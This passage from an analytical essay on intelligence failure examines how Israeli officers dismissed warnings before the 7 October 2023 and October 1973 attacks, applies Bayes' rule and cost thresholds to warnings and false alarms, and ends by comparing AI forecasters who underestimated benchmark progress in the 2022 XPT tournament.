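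The belief that Hamas was deterred had weaker support than the conception of 1973, which rested on stolen Egyptian documents. Stein points out that Israel inferred it mainly from what Hamas had not done. But an enemy may stay out of other people's fights either because it is deterred or because it is saving its forces for a bigger attack. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that the army's inquiry found Hamas had "systematically employed deception tactics that reinforced this perception". Hamas's leaders apparently staged conversations that they knew Israel would intercept.

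The belief may once have been true. In 2018 Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, told an interviewer that a new war was in nobody's interest, and asked who would want to face a nuclear power with slingshots. But DW reported that the army's inquiry concluded he had begun planning a large attack as early as 2017, so he may already have been misleading his listeners. Stein thinks Sinwar changed his mind in about 2021. Israeli intelligence noticed that year that he had become less predictable, but the general estimate of Hamas stayed the same.

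The second belief depended heavily on the border fence. Israel had spent more than a billion dollars on a 40-mile barrier with sensors, cameras, remotely operated machine guns and an underground wall to block tunnels. When someone asked Major General Eliezer Toledano, then head of Southern Command, about thousands of fighters breaking through, he reportedly answered that "there is no such scenario". A few dozen attackers had breached an earlier version of the fence in a 2016 simulation, and the army apparently never tested the new one in the same way.

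### The "Jericho Walls" plan

Israel had Hamas's plan of attack well over a year in advance. In April 2022, by Stein's account, the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, obtained a Hamas document from October 2021 that the Israelis called "Jericho Walls". It described a barrage of rockets, drones to disable the cameras and machine guns on the fence, and gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles who would capture army posts and villages and take hostages. It gave no date, but intelligence officers understood that Hamas would choose a Saturday or a Jewish holiday, when fewer soldiers were on duty, and 7 October 2023 was both.

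The document went to Toledano, the commanders of Unit 8200 and the Gaza Division, and the head of military intelligence, Major General Aharon Haliva. Intelligence leaders decided that Hamas could not carry out the plan. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025), a study on the army's website, reports that they called it "imaginary". Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, did not hear of it until after the attack.

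Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* dates the detailed plan to May 2022 and reports that Israeli intelligence had uncovered an earlier, more conceptual version in 2018 and brought it to the attention of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Major General Roni Numa heads an army panel on how officers handled these documents. According to the Palestinian newspaper Felesteen, citing the Israeli broadcaster Kan, the panel's preliminary findings are that the senior officers who discussed the 2022 document did not know about the earlier versions. Felesteen is a partisan source, but if the report is accurate, the officers judged a single ambitious document instead of asking why Hamas had been improving the same plan for years. Ben-Zvi described something similar in the 1973 case, when each small improvement in Egypt's forces looked unimportant by itself.

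Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan took it as a guide to the forces Hamas wanted to build, according to Ynet. This was a defensible reading, since armies draw up many plans they never use. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who wrote the operational version, opposed using it because he expected Israel to destroy Gaza in return. Sinwar and the military chief, Mohammed Deif, removed him from his post. An Israeli analyst who thought Hamas would be mad to carry out the plan therefore agreed with its author, but misjudged who would prevail inside Hamas.

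### Lookouts, a sergeant and a false alarm

Training to carry out an attack plan is a tactical indicator, even though the plan alone may be a fantasy. In the months before the attack, lookouts, the young women soldiers who watched the border on screens, reported that Hamas was flying drones near the fence every day, sometimes within 300 metres. About six weeks before the attack, they saw that Hamas had built an exact replica of an armed Israeli observation post in a training camp and was practising drone strikes on it. Their superiors dismissed the reports. One lookout later said that superiors had told them to be the army's eyes and leave decisions to others. Other lookouts complained that senior officers, all of them men, had dismissed their warnings partly out of male chauvinism.

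The most direct warning came in an e-mail from late September or early October, which reported that Hamas had forces trained to execute Jericho Walls and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". Stein attributes the e-mail to a lookout, but the Institute for Defense Analyses identifies the writer as "V", a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200. The Institute seems to be right, because the army honoured V on 4 October 2026 for her warnings, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). Her role matters for explaining the failure because officers might dismiss a lookout who saw only her own stretch of fence, but V was an intelligence specialist who had compared the exercises with the plan. By Ben-Zvi's definition, she had formed a tactical assumption of war, and her superiors overruled it.

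On 19 September 2023 intelligence officials in the Gaza Division also circulated a report on Hamas's training. Hamas units were practising raids on mock Israeli outposts, and learning how to guard captives and when they could execute them. So officers responsible for the border had this information in writing less than three weeks before the attack. According to the Israeli newspaper reports that Stein uses, intelligence officials still thought there was "no chance" of a significant ground attack.

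The army did respond to a smaller danger. Some officers in Southern Command thought that Hamas might raid a few outposts and take hostages around Yom Kippur, on 24–25 September, and recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused but sent extra infantry battalions to the border and alerted the air force. No attack came. Officers concluded that Sinwar had seen the preparations and backed down, which strengthened their belief that Hamas was deterred. The army has denied that it received warnings or considered a pre-emptive strike then, so this account is uncertain. If it is correct, it shows what the army would have done on 7 October if it had taken even a limited raid seriously enough.

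### The night of 6 October

At about 11 p.m. on 6 October, an intelligence officer received signs that a known Hamas commander was preparing to cross the border. The Gaza Division judged this to be routine training, and senior officers agreed in a telephone conference at midnight. Hamas men were also switching on mobile phones with Israeli SIM cards, which would work on Israel's networks. Stein writes that there were hundreds, but the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, counted 45 in its inquiry, activated gradually from the evening of 5 October until two hours before the attack, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Shin Bet's figure is probably more accurate because the agency had its own records.

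The Shin Bet had said that the cards, together with other signs, could point to an attack. It then discounted them because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before. That was a reasonable way to judge the cards alone, but it didn't explain why they coincided with other unusual activity. The army's inquiry counted five unusual signs that night, according to Israel365 News.

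Around 3 a.m. the chief of staff and the head of the Shin Bet, Ronen Bar, joined a second round of consultations. The officials again thought Hamas was training or, at worst, preparing an isolated kidnapping. They sent a small team trained to deal with limited incursions and alerted other special units. But they did not reinforce the border as the army had in September, and nobody informed Netanyahu.

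Two things besides belief contributed to the small response. One of Unit 8200's collection systems was down from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. The unit's commander says he reported the fault, but his message did not reach the senior officials, who may therefore have taken the system's silence as reassurance. Israel's leaders had been reassured in much the same way in 1973, by the silence of listening devices that Zeira had not left switched on. The army's inquiry also found that the wish to protect valuable sources contributed to the decision not to raise the alert, according to the BBC. Belief still mattered to that decision, because officers who expected a mass invasion would surely have risked a source to stop it.

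### Deterred or incapable

The Israeli army's inquiry found that the military had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its capabilities, according to Euronews (2025). DW reports that planners had expected Hamas to invade from at most eight points on the border, but it had prepared more than 60.

Each belief gave officers a reason to dismiss evidence against the other. An officer who read about Hamas's hostile aims could still think it was too weak to act on them, and one who saw its training could still think it was deterred. To expect the attack, an officer had to give up both beliefs at about the same time. In 1973 the beliefs about intent and capability were more closely linked, because Israel thought Egypt would not attack while it lacked the aircraft.

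The belief that Hamas was deterred did most of its harm early, when it led Israeli military intelligence to largely stop collecting information on what Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders intended and to concentrate on rockets. By 2023, according to Stein, the department responsible for warning of an invasion had only three junior staff. American intelligence had neglected North Korea before June 1950 for the same reason.

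On the last night, the belief about capability mattered more. Officers had by then accepted, as they had in September, that Hamas might attack in some way, and they sent a force suited to the raid they thought Hamas could carry out. This resembles Ben-Zvi's revised account of 1973, in which leaders came to expect an attack but underestimated its strength. That account only partly fits 2023, because most of the officials still thought an exercise was the most likely explanation.

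James Wirtz disagrees that Israel misjudged the balance of strength. In Military Strategy Magazine, he argues that officials believed the reports of planning and training and judged correctly that Hamas could not defeat the Israeli army, but that they imagined Hamas carrying out its plan against soldiers who were awake and ready. He applies the "risk paradox" of Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy, which holds that the riskier an operation looks, the less seriously the victim takes it, and the less risky it becomes.

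Wirtz has found the flaw in the reasoning, but that flaw is still an error about capability. What Hamas could do on a holiday morning depended on how many Israeli soldiers were ready for an attack. According to Stein, there were about 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks on the Gaza border. The estimate that Hamas could not break through was true only if the army was on alert, and the army used that estimate as a reason not to be on alert. Israeli analysts needed to estimate what Hamas could achieve against an army that was not expecting an attack.

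Shapira adds a third assumption, that Israeli intelligence was superior enough to notice a large attack in time. He argues that these beliefs were as much about Israel as about Hamas, since they concerned how well Israel's own deterrence, fence and intelligence worked. An intelligence service that regards studying the enemy as its whole job is badly placed to question such beliefs. Numa made a similar point in a talk reported in Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*: "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas."

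### Stein's political explanation

Ben-Zvi's thesis predicts that a settled belief will survive signs against it, but it doesn't predict which beliefs governments will protect most fiercely. Stein argues that this depends on their political priorities, because leaders question estimates that get in the way of what they want to do and accept those that help.

In December 2022 Netanyahu formed a government that depended on two far-right parties, whose main aim was to expand Israeli settlement in the West Bank. If Hamas was deterred, the government could focus its attention and troops on the West Bank. Hamas's rule in Gaza also kept the Palestinians divided, which made a Palestinian state less likely. In Stein's view, Netanyahu and his partners therefore had no incentive to ask how the intelligence services knew that Hamas was deterred.

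Her second piece of evidence is a set of warnings that Netanyahu did receive. His government was trying to weaken the Supreme Court, and hundreds of thousands of Israelis were protesting. Brigadier General Amit Sa'ar, the head of research in military intelligence, wrote to Netanyahu in March and July 2023 that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas saw the crisis as weakness and might attack. A week after the second letter, the head of the Shin Bet told him that war was coming. Netanyahu called the warnings exaggerated and let it be known that he wanted any future ones to include detailed evidence. Accepting the warnings would have meant giving up a law that his coalition partners wanted.

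This episode is hard to reconcile with Ben-Zvi's account. The intelligence services offered a general judgement that the enemies' view of Israel had changed, rather than tactical indicators that contradicted a strategic assumption. The prime minister rejected that judgement, apparently because accepting it would have hurt him politically. Jervis's idea of motivated bias describes this better than a simple failure to re-examine a belief does.

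It explains less about why the Gaza border was unprepared. Shapira notes that intelligence officials did not apply the warnings about weakened deterrence specifically to Gaza, and that Sa'ar himself expected an attack from the north. If Netanyahu had fully believed the warnings, he might have dropped the law or reinforced the Lebanese border and still left 400 soldiers facing Hamas.

The dates also suggest that the mistake did not originate in politics. Intelligence leaders dismissed Jericho Walls in 2022, months before the new government took office. According to Felesteen's summary of the Numa panel's preliminary findings, the belief that Hamas was deterred lasted under three chiefs of staff. Stein accepts that the politicians did not cause the estimate, but claims that their priorities fitted it so well that they removed a chance to correct it.

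How good that chance was depends on what would have happened if Netanyahu had asked. Meir and Dayan questioned their intelligence chiefs repeatedly in 1973 and were still surprised. Stein argues that this was because Zeira misled them about the listening devices. In 2023 an honest answer would have been that Israel had little direct evidence of what Hamas's commanders intended. A sceptical minister might have found this alarming, or he might have accepted Hamas's good behaviour since 2021 as sufficient evidence of its intentions. According to Stein, Netanyahu never received the 2022 plan or the reports from the night before the attack, so he could have challenged only the general estimate.

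Stein's strongest physical evidence is the distribution of Israeli troops. On 7 October Israel had 21 or 22 battalions in the West Bank and four or five facing Hezbollah, a much stronger enemy than any in the West Bank. Shortly before the attack, the army had moved two more companies to the West Bank from Southern Command's reserve. She thinks this distribution reflected the government's priorities. It would also have made sense to commanders who saw daily violence in the West Bank and thought Gaza was quiet, so the effects of politics and of the commanders' belief are hard to separate.

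On the evidence so far, Ben-Zvi's thesis better explains why officers dismissed the plan, the lookouts and V, while Stein's argument better explains why nobody above them pressed for a second opinion. But there is much more evidence about the officers. An expert committee that reported on the army's investigations in November 2025 found that the army had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" and had not raised its readiness, according to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*. In October 2026 the army declared its own inquiries concluded, but these did not examine the political leadership. To test Stein's argument, a successor to the Agranat Commission would have to question ministers and read their papers, which a state commission could do. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*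 that Israel was still waiting for a state commission on the third anniversary of the attack.

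## When it is reasonable to keep the assumption

The most serious weakness of Ben-Zvi's argument is that all five of the wars he studied began with, or included, an attack that surprised the defender. Showing that it is a mistake to keep a settled belief despite contrary signs also requires knowing how often governments did so and no attack came.

Suppose a government sees alarming troop movements on its border 50 times in 20 years. Each time it decides that its neighbour will not attack, and it is wrong only the last time. A historian who studies only that occasion will find a stubborn government that ignored plain signs. The historian will miss that the same reasoning was right the other 49 times, and that a government that always believed the signs would have mobilised 49 times unnecessarily.

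Erik Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, calls this error "selecting on the dependent variable", or choosing cases by their outcome. Gokarn (2025), in *The Victims of Success*, a student paper, tries to avoid it by comparing October 1973 and October 2023 with June 1967, which Gokarn counts as an Israeli intelligence success. Gokarn finds that Israeli analysts favoured evidence for what they already believed in all three years, but that Israel was complacent only in 1973 and 2023, and so mainly blames complacency. The comparison does not solve the problem, because Israel attacked first in 1967 and its analysts had no Egyptian attack to foresee. By Gokarn's own account, they probably overrated Egypt's wish to start a war.

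### How far a belief should bend

In an experiment by Bruner and Postman, people took longer to recognise playing cards that had the suits and colours switched, and sometimes mistook them for ordinary cards. Expecting ordinary cards is a good habit for anyone who plays with ordinary packs. Jervis argued on similar grounds that people who fit new information to their existing beliefs are not necessarily irrational. He used "irrational" only for people who act under pressures they would not accept as legitimate if they were aware of them. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reviews the book in which he separates rational from irrational "cognitive consistency".

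An analyst who has watched a quiet border for ten years should need more than one odd report before expecting a war. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much more evidence is needed. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, use the rule as the standard for judging whether people learn from new information without bias.

The rule follows from counting the ways in which a sign can appear. Write A for an attack this month, N for no attack, and S for the sign. The probability that an attack is coming and the sign appears is P(A) × P(S given A). The probability that no attack is coming and the sign appears anyway is P(N) × P(S given N). Once the analyst has seen the sign, these are the only possibilities left, and dividing one by the other gives the new odds:

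P(A given S) / P(N given S) = [P(A) / P(N)] × [P(S given A) / P(S given N)]

P(A) is the *prior*, the probability the analyst gave to an attack before weighing the sign, and P(A) / P(N) expresses it as odds. P(S given A) / P(S given N) is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times as probable the sign is if an attack is coming as it is if no attack is coming. So the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

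In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack in any month, so he would expect 20 attacks in 1,000 months. The enemy always moves bridging equipment to the border before attacking, but also does so in a tenth of the months when it does not attack, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The analyst would see the equipment move 118 times, 20 times before an attack and 98 times in months without one. When he sees it move, the chance of an attack is 20 in 118, or 17 per cent.

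Suppose the enemy also cancels all leave, which it does before every attack and in a tenth of peaceful months. If the two signs are independent in peacetime, both will appear in only about 10 peaceful months, compared with 20 months with an attack, so the probability of an attack rises to 67 per cent.

But an exercise may explain both signs. If the enemy moves bridging equipment in peacetime only when it holds an exercise, and cancels leave for four exercises out of five, both signs will appear together in about 78 peaceful months. The cancelled leave then raises the probability of an attack only from 17 to 20 per cent.

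| Prior | After the first sign | After a second, independent sign | After a second sign that an exercise usually explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 58% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In October 1973, Israeli analysts were right not to treat each new preparation on the canal as a separate warning, but the Soviet evacuation needed another explanation.

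No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Nobody can say what number Zeira had in mind in December 1972 when he called the chance of a canal crossing "close to zero". If it was one in a thousand, two independent signs, each ten times as likely if a crossing was coming as if it was not, would still have left the odds at about ten to one against. Someone who starts with so low a prior can follow Bayes' rule and still be surprised, so the prior needs good evidence too.

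Weak signs can also add up to a strong case. In the invented example, a single sign that is one and a half times as likely before an attack as in peace would raise the probability from 2 to 3 per cent, which an analyst might reasonably ignore. Ten such signs, if independent, would together raise it to 54 per cent. But an analyst who compares each report with his original belief and then forgets the report will stay near 3 per cent, however many arrive. American analysts apparently did much the same before the October war, when they compared each day's reports only with the previous day's.

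Analysts also go wrong if they count a belief twice. An analyst who strongly expects peace may reasonably conclude that a column of tanks is probably on exercise. But Jervis's defence does not cover then reporting the exercise as fresh evidence that the enemy wants peace, since the analyst relied on that belief to judge the tanks harmless.

The rule is limited in practice because nobody knows the real likelihood ratios. An enemy can also change them by holding regular exercises, which make its preparations more common in peacetime and so less informative as signs of an attack.

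### The alarm of spring 1973

In April 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt and Syria would attack in May. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* quotes the minutes of a 24 April meeting where Zeira told Golda Meir and other ministers about the warnings. He said they came from "authorized sources" and described an attack by air and on the ground. But he thought Egypt was unlikely to open fire in May because it had no chance of winning, and suggested it was inflating the danger of war to make an impression abroad. Meir was less sure, because Israel's neighbours "do not always do logical things".

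Dayan and Elazar had the army prepare for war anyway, in an alert known as Blue-White. May passed without an attack.

Many Israelis came to believe that the alert had deterred Egypt and Syria. According to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), a journal article based on Israeli minutes and Egyptian memoirs, the two countries had not been about to attack. Israel's government, generals and intelligence officers did not think war was imminent. Most of their measures were for the longer term, and they called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

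The article traces the excitement to the aircraft that Egypt received in April, Mirages from Libya and Hunters from Iraq. They met the conception's condition that Egypt be able to strike inside Israel. The government therefore told the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer. The war came then, but nobody acted on the directive in late September and early October.

If this account is right, Israel re-examined its strategic assumption in the spring, using the test that the assumption itself provided, and was right about that spring. That counts heavily against Ben-Zvi's 1976 finding, but it makes October harder to explain, because analysts were again relying on Egypt's weakness in the air. Part of the explanation may be that Zeira argued on 24 April from the general balance of power, so he could keep calling war unlikely whichever aircraft Egypt had.

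Events seemed to prove him right. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* describes a belief in the army that its strength deterred Egypt and Syria. The belief dated from 1971 but gained most of its force when no war came that spring. A quiet May was good evidence against an attack that month and some reason to doubt the sources that had predicted one, but it was weak evidence for so general a belief and gave little indication of whether an attack would come in the autumn.

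Roger Merrick, a junior analyst at the US State Department, wrote that same May that Sadat had run out of political alternatives. The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown* reports that he put the chance of war within six months at better than even unless the United States came up with a credible peace initiative. If a forecaster gave exactly even odds and thought war equally likely in each of the six months, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate only to about 45 per cent after one quiet month. Merrick and Zeira could therefore both be right about May, but only Merrick's forecast was useful in October.

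In *The Negative and the Print* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired Greek air force general Konstantinos Nizamis writes that the alert cost Israel millions, embarrassed its leaders and made later warnings less credible, so that the army could hardly face another mobilisation within months. If the reservists had come for a parade, some of the expense may not have been due to the alert.

But Israel also benefited from the Blue-White alert, even though war did not come in May. During the alert the army moved the 179th Armoured Brigade, a reserve unit that could mobilise quickly, to a camp nearer the Golan. In INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, the Israeli scholar Azar Gat credits this move, together with the tanks sent north in the autumn, with saving the Golan in October.

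An alarm may also look false because the attacker saw the defender getting ready and called off the attack. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the American military academy, calls this the "warning paradox". It cites reports that Hamas first planned its assault for the eve of Passover in 2023 and cancelled it after noticing changes in Israeli deployments. The Israeli army dismissed the episode as a false alarm, which may have made officers reluctant to pass on later warnings. The evidence is thin, as it is for the similar story about Yom Kippur that year. If either story is true, the army should have become more worried rather than less.

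### Midway and the value of precise warning

In June 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor, the Japanese navy sailed to attack Midway, an American-held atoll north-west of Hawaii. American intelligence warned Admiral Chester Nimitz, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet. He believed the warning, and his forces took the Japanese by surprise.

Dahl uses Midway as his main example of success in conventional war. In his view, the key to preventing surprise is precise intelligence about the particular attack, and leaders who will listen to it and act, rather than more imagination or better analysis. A precise warning identifies the attacker and specifies what he will do, where, when and why. General warnings that an enemy is hostile and growing stronger seldom give a leader enough to act on.

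According to the Combating Terrorism Center, Dahl divides earlier explanations of intelligence failure into three schools. Traditionalists blame how people think, reformists blame how governments organise their agencies, and contrarians blame poor collection. Ben-Zvi's 1976 argument is traditionalist. Kahn's argument that the United States had no evidence of the coming raid on Hawaii is contrarian. Much of Dahl's own argument is also contrarian, since he wants better collection more than better analysis.

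Bayes' rule helps explain why precision matters. Armies often move bridges in peacetime, but they rarely produce a detailed order to attack a named place on a named day. A report of such an order has a high likelihood ratio if the source is reliable, and it can overcome a low prior by itself. A leader who demands this kind of evidence before giving up a settled belief is reasonable if someone can get it. The demand is much less reasonable when the enemy has told almost nobody about its plans, as was the case with Egypt in 1973.

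Midway is a weaker test of Ben-Zvi's thesis than it looks. The United States and Japan had already been at war for half a year, so Nimitz did not have to give up a belief that Japan would stay at peace. He also knew what Japanese carriers had done at Pearl Harbor, which would have made anyone more receptive to warnings. Kimmel had far poorer information than Nimitz, although a reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly summarises Dahl as finding that information was available before both battles and that the main difference was whether commanders were willing to believe it. Because the two cases differ in both information and receptivity, which Dahl considers necessary, they cannot show which mattered more.

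Calling a commander "receptive" also risks the same circular argument as calling a belief fixed does in Ben-Zvi's thesis. If a historian calls a commander receptive because he acted on a warning, then receptive commanders act on warnings by definition. How the commander treated earlier reports would be better evidence.

Dahl's wider selection of cases is an improvement. It includes a chapter on how police stopped a plan for a "day of terror" in New York, and an appendix on failed plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. These plots can show what successful warnings have in common. They are less helpful on whether warning can prevent a war, because a government that learns of an invasion still has to face an army, while police can stop a plot by arresting a dozen conspirators.

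### Gat's unbroken record

Gat claims that every strategic surprise attempted in the twentieth century succeeded. He lists 13 cases, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, including all five of Ben-Zvi's wars. He uses "strategic surprise" to mean surprise at the very start of a war, and accepts that attempts at surprise during a war have a mixed record, so Midway does not contradict him.

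Gat calls his list complete, but it omits the German attacks on Norway and the Netherlands in 1940, which started the war for those countries. Both attacks succeeded, so adding them would strengthen his record. Still, a list that misses well-known successes may also miss failures. Gat argues that historians know twentieth-century wars too well to have overlooked any. His argument does not cover attacks that were planned and then called off, as Hamas may have done at Passover in 2023, because historians of war have little reason to study battles that did not take place.

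Gat's figure also doesn't measure how often an army on the border attacks, which is what a government facing one needs to know. He counts how often a defender was unready when an attack came, and that could be every time even if 99 build-ups in 100 ended peacefully.

Gat gives good reasons to think that many build-ups end without war. A government may mass troops to extract concessions, to impress its own public, because it fears an attack, or for an exercise. In 1990 American satellites could see the Iraqi army near Kuwait in great detail. The United States, Kuwait and Israeli military intelligence all thought that Iraq was bluffing to win a disputed oil field. Gat remarks that interpreting a build-up as a bluff is correct in many cases that never lead to war. Those cases are missing from his list for the same reason they are missing from Ben-Zvi's.

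Avner Barnea, another Israeli writer on intelligence, replied in INSS's *Strategic Surprise* that warnings do sometimes work. The Mossad told Israel's leaders a year ahead that the Shah of Iran would probably fall, and they stocked up on oil. The Shin Bet warned of a Jewish underground group's plan to destroy the al-Aqsa Mosque. American and British intelligence told Ukraine that Russia would invade in 2022 and gave the planned date.

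None of these examples refutes Gat's claim, which was about attacks by states in the previous century. A revolution and a terrorist plot are not surprise attacks by a state, and Barnea concedes that Ukraine's leaders disregarded the warning. But Gat does treat the American success of 2022 as an exception. He notes that Russia postponed the invasion by only two days from the date the Americans announced, and infers that the Americans may have had a source inside the Russian leadership. If so, they had the precise warning that Dahl thinks necessary, but Ukraine's leaders lacked the receptiveness he also thinks necessary.

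Barnea disagrees with Gat mainly about what to do. He thinks Israel could get better warnings if it reformed its intelligence services, which he says it has never seriously tried. After 1973 the Agranat Commission recommended an independent intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, took the job but resigned after a year because he lacked resources and the agencies would not cooperate. No one replaced him. Gat answers that no reform or structure has altered the record in any country. But he also denies that surprise is almost inevitable. He thinks that warning is seldom all or nothing, and that a country should keep enough forces ready to prevent a catastrophe if no warning comes.

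### Mobilising against an unlikely attack

Whether to expect an attack and whether to prepare for one are separate decisions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mobilising costs 1 unit, in money and disruption, and prevents 20 units of damage if an attack comes. If the probability of an attack is *p*, mobilising prevents 20 × *p* units of damage on average, so it is worthwhile when 20 × *p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 5 per cent.

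The analyst in the earlier example should therefore wait while he thinks the chance of an attack is 2 per cent, and mobilise once the bridging equipment raises it to 17 per cent. He should mobilise then even though he still thinks peace is about five times as likely as war, and even if he is right about that. Copple objects to waiting for unambiguous warning for the same reason, since a leader who insists on near-certainty acts as if mobilising were almost as bad as being attacked.

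A word like "low" is therefore nearly useless to a minister. A 2 per cent chance and a 17 per cent chance are both low, but they call for opposite decisions. When Zeira told ministers that the probability of war was low, they could not tell whether it was above or below their own threshold, which they probably had not worked out.

Elazar seems to have understood this distinction in December 1972. According to the Israel State Archives, he accepted Zeira's estimate that Egypt was unlikely to fight, but said that Israel could not skip its preparations because Sadat might do "illogical and stupid things". Barnea criticizes the officers who consulted before dawn on 7 October 2023 for asking how probable an attack was and neglecting how much harm it would do if they were wrong. He would plot probability against impact, and he thinks a severe enough impact should have led them to raise the alert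 at dawn even though they thought an attack improbable.

Barnea also considers that the officers may have underestimated the impact. Capability assessments affect the decision here, because leaders who believe their regular army can hold the line will think that calling up reserves early saves much less, perhaps 4 units instead of 20. The threshold then rises from 5 to 25 per cent, and a 17 per cent chance of attack no longer seems to justify mobilising. Dayan's low opinion of the Arab armies may have affected his decision about the reserves in this way in October 1973.

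Less burdensome precautions are justified at lower probabilities of attack. If dispersing aircraft imposes a loss of 0.05 units but prevents a loss of 5 units in an attack, it is worth doing whenever the chance of attack exceeds 1 per cent. A government can therefore take some precautions short of full mobilisation while still believing that peace will hold. On this reasoning, Stalin could have dispersed his aircraft in early June 1941 even if he thought war that month very unlikely. The threshold is higher for measures that might provoke the enemy, because they risk starting a war.

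### Living with false alarms

A government with a threshold of 5 per cent has to accept many false alarms. If its estimates are accurate, about 19 of every 20 mobilisations at probabilities just above the threshold will be unnecessary. These will look like mistakes afterwards, even though the policy is right.

However, false alarms change how people respond to the next warning. Soldiers get tired, employers complain and ministers trust their analysts less. Suppose each false alarm does a further 1 unit of damage. Mobilising then does 1 unit of damage if an attack comes and 2 if it doesn't, which raises the threshold from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. A government that has just had a damaging false alarm therefore has some reason to wait for stronger evidence, as long as it remembers that its reservists' tiredness has not changed the enemy's plans.

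Zeira later defended himself with a story about two parrots, which Gat quotes from Aviram Barkai's book on the 1973 war. A red parrot predicts war every day, and a blue parrot predicts peace. Zeira asked which parrot you would believe after the blue one had been right for thousands of days.

An analyst who always predicts peace has a better record than one who always predicts an attack, but neither is worth listening to. Each says the same thing before an attack as in peacetime, so the forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Zeira was right that nobody can act on an alarm that never stops, and the same is true of constant reassurance. Ministers kept an intelligence service to tell them when the danger changed.

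A country can also overcorrect after a surprise. Nizamis argues that the shock of 1973 eventually produced the opposite error, a settled belief that Iran was an urgent threat to Israel's existence. In his account, this belief led Israel and the United States to misjudge Iran when they attacked it on 28 February 2026. He says they discounted contrary evidence, including the finding by international nuclear inspectors that there was no sign of an active Iranian weapons programme.

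If Nizamis is right, this would be a rare example of people continuing to believe in a danger despite signs of peace, the combination missing from Ben-Zvi's findings. But he calls his conclusions about 2026 provisional, because they rest on news reports, think-tank assessments and official statements. Even on his account, the attackers overrated Iran's hostility but underrated its strength. The failed predictions he lists include that Iran's government would collapse quickly and that its missile fire would be manageable.

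## AI forecasters who expected less than the results showed

Forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often believe in a *capability ceiling*, a level of performance that AI systems, or a given way of building them, will not pass. This belief is like the strategic assumption in a surprise attack, and test results are like the tactical indicators. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI cannot do original mathematics, then reads that an AI system has helped to prove a famous conjecture. He has to give up the belief, doubt the result, or find an explanation that fits both. Israeli analysts faced a similar choice in October 1973, when they explained the Egyptian army on the Suez Canal as an exercise.

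Some AI researchers hold a belief like the Israeli conception, that an event won't happen until a particular condition is met. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 52.4 per cent of 103 AI researchers told the publication Cybernews in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require a fundamental discovery. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The researchers may be right, but anyone who watches only for that discovery could miss a route to AGI that doesn't need it, as Israel did when it watched for bombers and Sadat decided to attack without them.

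Forecasting AI progress differs from predicting a surprise attack in several ways. No attacker picks a date and hides it, and a company with a good result usually wants to announce it. Forecasters mostly judge capabilities, which makes them more like Dayan on the morning of 6 October than like Zeira. Results also arrive every few weeks, so forecasters have many chances to revise. And researchers can score the same people on dozens of questions, including the ones they got right, whereas historians of surprise attack mostly have only failures to study.

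To show that a forecaster made the error Ben-Zvi described, we need a belief that he stated in advance, contrary results that he knew about, and a revision that was too small for those results. A low forecast is not enough, because if a forecaster gives many events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Most published scores show only that a forecast was too low.

### The 2022 tournament

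In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 169 forecasters took part in four stages over four months. About half were experts on the subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. They answered 172 questions, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

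In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups also expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The climate technology error counts against the simplest explanation for the AI error, that careful forecasters always expect things to stay much as they are.

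A shared belief about AI would make forecasters miss in the same direction, but a single surprise would too. If AI research sped up after 2022 for a reason nobody foresaw, forecasts on many AI questions would be too low at once. Those misses would be weaker evidence of a shared belief than the same number of independent misses, just as the many signs in 1973 were weaker evidence of an attack because one military exercise could explain them.

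The forecasters underestimated AI results on several standard tests, including MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions that test understanding of long texts). Their forecasts were further off for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-medal performance by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

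An event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss proves little about the forecasters. The outcome does favour the experts' estimate, which was nearly four times as high as the superforecasters'.

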